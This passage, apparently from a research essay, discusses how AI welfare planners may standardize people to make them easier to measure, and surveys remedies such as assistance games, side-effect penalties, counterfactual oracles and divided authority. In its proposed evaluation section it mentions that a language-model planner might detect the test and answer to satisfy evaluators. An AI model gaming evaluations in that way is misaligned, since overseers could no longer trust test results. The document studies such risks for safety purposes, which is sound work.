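If a rule pays 2 for every text message and c is 0.5, people send four extra texts. For a behavior that is harder to fake, c might be 8, and the same payment would change it by only a quarter of a unit. A designer who knows c for each behavior can give less weight to the ones that are easy to fake.

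To measure how readily people would change their phone use, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded it. In some weeks the app paid them to change one behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. The app later offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone it predicted was a high earner, and made similar offers for other traits. Some participants could see the exact rule the app used.

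An ordinary rule performed 23 percent worse when people were shown it, while a rule that accounted for how hard each behavior is to change performed only 9.3 percent worse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants agencies to explain their decisions. However, phone use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income, and the participants had little time to find new ways to game the rules. Real lenders face more determined opponents. One fraudster described in the paper used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

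Rules that resist gaming give the most weight to things people find hard to change, so an honest applicant with a low score may have no practical way to raise it.

Officials can game a rule too. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for deciding who was poor. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. Anecdotally, families were also "borrowing and lending children".

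### Language models in the office

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports that public bodies have moved from trying out AI to using it in services for citizens. The paper presents a framework that helps the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch agencies choose between language models, and it includes quality, bias and efficiency scores for more than 30 models. Which models fit a government's values in its own language is still largely an open question, according to the paper.

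Amsterdam spent years building a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Hoping to avoid another benefits scandal, the city consulted experts and tested the model for bias. It dropped the model after a live pilot in 2023, in which Smart Check was still biased, though against different groups than before, and did no better than caseworkers.

In 2025 ProPublica reported that staff of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used a language model to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model received only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes overstated the price, in one case listing a $35,000 contract at $34 million. Giving it the full documents would have fixed some of these errors, but would not have shown which contracts a hospital depended on.

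Planning offices are one case where AI reduces the need for uniformity. In 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool that turns old planning files, including handwritten notes and blurry maps, into standard digital records without changing the streets they describe.

Residents are also adapting. A British service called Objector charges £45 to scan a planning application, rank the possible grounds for objection and write the letter. Planning officers can consider only certain grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, so the service recasts a neighbour's dislike as one of those. This could help people who don't know the rules, but it could also fill the files with similar letters that hide the neighbours' real concerns.

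If officials then use a language model to summarize the letters, their picture of local opinion will depend on two layers of software. *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that researchers should rethink how they evaluate models that analyse public comments. An official who reads one model's summary cannot know that another model would have sorted the same comments differently.

Similar pressures could arise in child welfare, the setting of *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026). Caseworkers who know that a model will process their notes may start writing to suit the model and leave out unusual details that a colleague would have found useful. This is still a guess, because few studies have followed an office long enough to see whether its records or its clients change after it adopts a language model.

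### Misreading people, leaving them out and changing them

Most of these systems misread or missed people without changing how they lived. In Australia, a computer assumed that casual workers had steady hours, but this did not make their hours steady. People mainly changed the evidence about themselves, by hunting for payslips, hiding televisions or sending extra texts. This fits the optimists' view that an agency with plenty of data has less need to rearrange people than a Spanish governor assigning surnames from a catalogue.

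This is only weak support, because the agencies had not given these systems the power to do anything else. Robodebt could raise a debt and Novissi could choose whom to pay, but neither could move a village or tell farmers what to grow. None of the cases shows what a planner with those powers would do.

An agency that cannot read someone's circumstances may leave that person out, which is easier than changing how they live. The household example did not include this option. Novissi left out people without phones. The phone was partly a way to deliver the money, so even a government that knew everything about its citizens might have required one during an epidemic. But the government needed a recent call history only to work out who was poor.

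If aid in Togo depended on a call history every year, poor villagers would have good reason to buy phones and make calls, and the population would become more legible without any official having ordered or planned it. Those who could not afford to do so would be missing from both the data and the payments. Half of the rural people interviewed in 2018 and 2019 had no phone of their own, and a planner that measured welfare from phone records would not detect whether their lives got worse.

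## Ways to keep a welfare optimizer from simplifying what it serves

One way to reduce legibility-seeking is to collect better data, for example by surveying the villagers whom Togo's phone records missed. Designers also need remedies for planners that still have poor data about people. Such a planner simplifies society only if it has the power to do so, simplifying is easier than learning, its objective omits part of the value of variety, and nobody stops it. Each remedy targets at least one of these conditions.

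### Scott's rules for planners

Near the end of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott offers four rules of thumb:

1. Take small steps, and observe the result of each one before planning the next.
2. Prefer changes that are easy to undo.
3. Plan for surprises, for example by preparing land so that it can grow any of several crops.
4. Assume that people who join the project later will find ways to improve it.

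All four rules assume that the planner's knowledge is incomplete. In a leaflet that Scott admired, Yale's health clinic advised readers to eat as varied a diet as possible, because researchers had discovered many essential nutrients in the previous two decades and would probably discover more. For the same reason, a planner could keep a variety of crops or houses without knowing what each one is good for.

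Reversibility also makes standardizing a worse investment. In the household example, extra readings of each household's needs cost 0.3 a year, while standardizing the houses cost 2 once, which was cheaper in the long run. If residents can convert their houses back, and usually do so after three years, standardizing costs about 0.67 a year, so the planner does better by learning what each household needs.

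To show why planners need other people's inventiveness, Scott describes a study of two East German factories that kept going largely because of two employees with modest positions. One improvised repairs to old machinery. The other drove around the country bartering soap powder, wine and other goods for spare parts. Neither role appeared on the organization chart, so a planner that enforced the chart would have stopped production.

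Small steps give people time to intervene only if the harm appears quickly. The first spruce crop in Germany, for example, looked like a success for eighty years. Small steps also don't suit some useful projects, such as sewer systems, which don't work until they are mostly built.

Caution can also protect injustice. Scott says that the societies planners wanted to replace were often so oppressive that almost any change seemed preferable. He credits the first land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China, which were large steps, with freeing millions of people from virtual serfdom. A planner can't determine from his rules how much welfare to give up for caution.

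### Asking before acting

Another remedy is to make the system uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to ask people what they would lose. AI researchers study this with assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant try to maximize the same reward but only the human knows what it is.

Suppose a planner can help a household more accurately if the household moves to a standard house, and the improvement is worth 1.2. The planner thinks the household is equally likely to lose 0.2 or 1.8 by giving up its old house. Moving every household without asking would produce an average net gain of 0.2. If the planner asks first and moves only the households that would lose 0.2, half of all households gain 1.0 and the rest stay as they are, for an average gain of 0.5. Asking is therefore worth 0.3 per household.

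The protection weakens as the planner becomes more confident. If it were 95 percent sure that the loss was 0.2, asking would be worth only 0.03, and it might not ask. An assistance game does little to protect people whose losses the planner has confidently underestimated.

The method has also been hard to compute. Most early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) notes that finding the best strategy during an interaction is still intractable in general, but identifies a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the person's goal. For example, if two ways of stacking blocks suit the task equally well, the person picks the one that best reveals the goal. A robot that expects this can learn the goal at once, while one that assumes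 the person is only doing the task may be unable to tell the possible goals apart.

In this solution, people make themselves easier to read. That is harmless with toy blocks, but a farmer who chose crops partly to send the right signal to a planner would suffer some of the harm that legibility causes. Assistants may also have to keep learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers cases where the person's preferences change, and gives efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn what to do.

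Asking people what they need favours what they can put into words. A farmer may say that her family has always grown three crops together, without knowing that the mixture limits disease, while a neighbour who wants a tractor can explain exactly why. A planner that relies on their answers will probably give the tractor too much weight. It could correct for this by also watching what people do, since a farmer who keeps planting the mixture at some expense presumably has a reason.

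*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but points out that the system is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent what the person cares about. If a family believes nobody should trade its land, the planner's model would still represent that belief as a high price.

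Learning by asking also takes a lot of work. The basic game has one human, but a planner with a million households would have to ask many of them. It could ask fewer questions if the households were more alike, so it would still have an incentive to standardize them.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers could instead discourage the planner from changing anything it doesn't need to change. This is a substitute for listing everything people value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form:

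total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from some baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it will walk around a vase if the detour is short.

Even a crude penalty on standardizing could help. A household planner that ignored residents' losses would standardize for a gain of only 0.035 when it had a good signal. With a poor signal, the gain was 1.2, and standardizing did make people better off. Any penalty between those two numbers would lead to the right choice in both cases.

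The harder problem is choosing the baseline in a society that would change anyway. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. The last column of the table applies each one to a village.

| Baseline | Result in the simulation | Possible result in a village |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it | The planner stops young people from moving to the city |
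| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earned a reward for saving a vase, then put it back where it would break | The planner opens a school, then steers its graduates back into farm work |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | With a suitable measure of d, the agent avoided both mistakes | Earlier harm becomes part of the baseline, so the planner has no reason to repair it |

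*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains what each baseline assumes. Using the starting state assumes that the world is already well arranged for what people want. Comparing with the latest step assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to the agent. The first assumption favors those who benefit from the existing arrangement.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a government. In the simulations, it means the agent behaves as if it had been switched off. If a pension agency did nothing, thousands of people would lose their income, so continuing to pay them would count as a large effect. The designers would have to define the default as continuing existing programmes, then decide which programmes count.

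A simple penalty for making the baseline unreachable is as large for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which measures how much less easily, on average, the agent can reach each possible state of the world. This is close to a mathematical version of Scott's preference for reversible changes, since a planner that replaced a crop but kept the seed could still replant it and would incur only a small penalty.

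A penalty based on the share of possible states that an action puts out of reach can still protect variety only weakly. Suppose ten villages each have their own traditional seed, and a seed that dies out can't be recovered. There are 1,024 combinations of surviving and lost seeds. Losing the first seed puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second loss adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. After the first few losses, the planner would have little reason to spare the remaining seeds. Designers could fix this by scoring each village separately, but they would first have to know that the villages' seeds differed.

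Krakovna and colleagues accept that other bad incentives may exist which they have not considered.

### Richer descriptions of values

If an objective leaves out too much, designers could try to describe people's values in more detail. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two common ways of representing values. A ranking of preferences cannot distinguish a career that someone wants from one they chose under social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which also represent why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values.

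Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the model asked what they would pay attention to in making the choice, they mentioned things like whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements in a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and result fair, even if their own value had not won.

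A planner that interviewed hill farmers this way might learn that they cared about tending their parents' graves, which a survey of life satisfaction would miss. The result on fairness is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants were judging how a chatbot should answer, and none of them stood to lose a home. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

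Someone must still turn the values into criteria. Klingefjord and Edelman have proposed AI intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much they improve customers' lives. The Cosmos Institute replies that these payments would depend on "a system's approximation of a person's approximation" of a good life. Most people would never inspect the judgements involved, and if intermediaries competed, customers would have to choose between rival theories of what is good for them. Edelman and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how to measure benefits such as meaningful work without inviting manipulation.

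They also say that a description of flourishing should be easy to model mathematically. This could bring back the original problem, because a planner would find some values easier to model than others. The interviews deliberately filter out preferences that are only a means to something else, which might include a poor farmer's wish for cash. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* gives a discouraging precedent from social media. At least one large platform said it had changed its algorithm to favour "meaningful" interactions, but critics questioned whether it had done more than replace one superficial metric with another.

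### Forecasts that nobody reads

A system that only answers questions cannot resettle anyone, but if it is rewarded for accuracy, it still has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, as in the example of the village school.

The counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, removes this incentive. Everitt and colleagues explain how it works. After someone submits a question, a biased coin selects one of two modes:

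- **Read mode:** people read the answer, and the system's reward is 0 whether or not the answer is correct.
- **Reward mode:** nobody reads the answer. When the true outcome is known, a machine compares the two and gives the system a reward of 1 or −1.

The system can influence the world only in read mode, when it gains nothing by doing so. It would gain from influencing the world in reward mode, but nobody sees its answer then. The system therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

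If the village school normally stays open when officials have no forecast, the oracle should predict that 90 of the 100 families will stay. It could not earn a reward by predicting an exodus and causing the school to close.

Officials might have to wait ten years to score one of the oracle's answers. They would also need to close some schools without consulting the oracle to get reliable forecasts of the effects of closure. Context swapping similarly aims to stop a learner from benefiting from changes it has made, but it worked poorly when the environments differed.

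A planner that must act cannot use the method, because its output is a decision, such as where to build a clinic, and a decision that nobody carries out has no effect on welfare to score. A government could use an oracle for forecasts and leave the decisions to officials, but the officials would still have an incentive to make people easier to forecast.

### Dividing authority

A government can also limit what any one system can change. Fernández Salguero points to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies have overlapping authority. Local bodies keep their knowledge and ability to adapt, while higher ones set common standards, redistribute money and settle conflicts. This arrangement is not the same as privatization. Fernández Salguero's simulation does not test it, because the simulation treats the planner as a single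 algorithm.

Dividing authority among districts reduces the planner's power and makes it more likely that someone will stop the planner. It also lets districts keep different plans, so if a village plan fails in one district, there are still alternatives elsewhere to compare it with. But districts that use the same AI model may all make the same mistake at once, even if each has its own council.

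A right to refuse can supply information that the planner lacks. In the household example, a family loses 0.5 by giving up the old house. Moving improves the help the family receives by only 0.035 if the planner's signal is good, so the family refuses, but by 1.2 if the signal is poor, so the family accepts. The planner doesn't need to know how much the family would lose by giving up the house. This works only if families understand what they would gain and can refuse without losing other benefits.

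A right to appeal helps people challenge individual decisions, and a right to leave helps when a whole district goes wrong. But people can only leave if there is somewhere different to go, and poor families often can't afford to move. Elections are another check. In the simulated economy that Karten and colleagues built, regular votes raised overall welfare further, though a majority could still neglect a minority.

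These protections make coordination harder. One household that refuses to sell its land can delay a flood barrier that would protect thousands, and people who refuse vaccination can prolong an outbreak. Separate districts may keep incompatible records, so a family that moves has to prove everything again. William Farr could trace London's 1866 cholera outbreak because every district reported deaths to him in a common format.

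Central government could reasonably standardize the records that districts need to share, such as causes of death, and let districts differ on housing and crops. It would also have to protect people from local bodies, since powerful villagers can oppress others on the basis of class, sex and age. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model suggests that keeping control local means giving up more as the gains from coordination grow. A government might reasonably accept that loss where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

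### A test for evaluators

The earlier idea of an experiment in a simulated district could also become a safety check before a government gives a planner real power. An evaluator could set it up like the household example, with an objective that includes what residents lose by moving. The test would have three stages:

1. Give the planner perfect observation, including how each household would respond to every option.
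2. Add noise to what it observes, a little at a time, and record when it starts to standardize.
3. Repeat this with different values for the residents' loss.

The earlier formula gives the right answer for each case if the variance of households' needs falls from 4 to 1 as before and standardizing costs the planner nothing.

| Residents' loss from moving | Noise above which standardizing raises welfare |
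|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 |

A planner that standardizes even with perfect observation must do so for some reason other than easier observation, such as a learned preference for uniform plans. Better sensors would not help, so the developers would need to look at its training.

If the planner leaves the houses alone under perfect observation but standardizes them once the noise is high enough, it is legibility-seeking. This is not a failure if it switches at about the noise levels in the table. If it switches much earlier, it is undervaluing the old houses or overestimating the gain from uniform ones. The most worrying result would be a switching point that stayed the same when the residents' loss rose from 0.1 to 1.0, because the planner would then be ignoring a loss that its objective included.

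A planner that never standardizes might be too cautious. With noise of 4 and a loss of 0.5, leaving the houses alone leaves each household 0.7 worse off. The planner might also be too weak to discover the strategy. If it is a language model, it might have detected the test and answered to satisfy the evaluators. Evaluators could check for test detection by disguising the choice, for example as a decision about software for small businesses. They could then add a side-effect penalty or a right to refuse and measure how far each moves the switching point.

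No published evaluation seems to test whether a welfare planner standardizes the people it serves. The nearest is a benchmark by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. They had 20 language models hand out tasks, which stood for job opportunities, to 12 smaller models of differing ability. The score was

(1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment

where the Gini coefficient is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 if a single recipient gets them all.

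Most of the models favoured productive recipients, which led to severe inequality. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest scored 36.5. Choosing at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models. Threats or temptations in the prompt could make a model's choices fairer but less efficient. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but their sensitivity to wording suggests that evaluators should repeat such tests with several prompts.

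The models in this benchmark could not standardize the recipients because they had no way to change them. Researchers could add that option by letting the allocator use some of its resources to replace any recipient with a copy of a standard model. They could then vary how much information the allocator had about each recipient's abilities, and how much the score rewarded keeping the recipients different.

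*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives some support to the earlier concern that simulated residents may be too alike. It warns that language models tend to behave like an "average persona", so a good result in simulation may not carry over to a real district.
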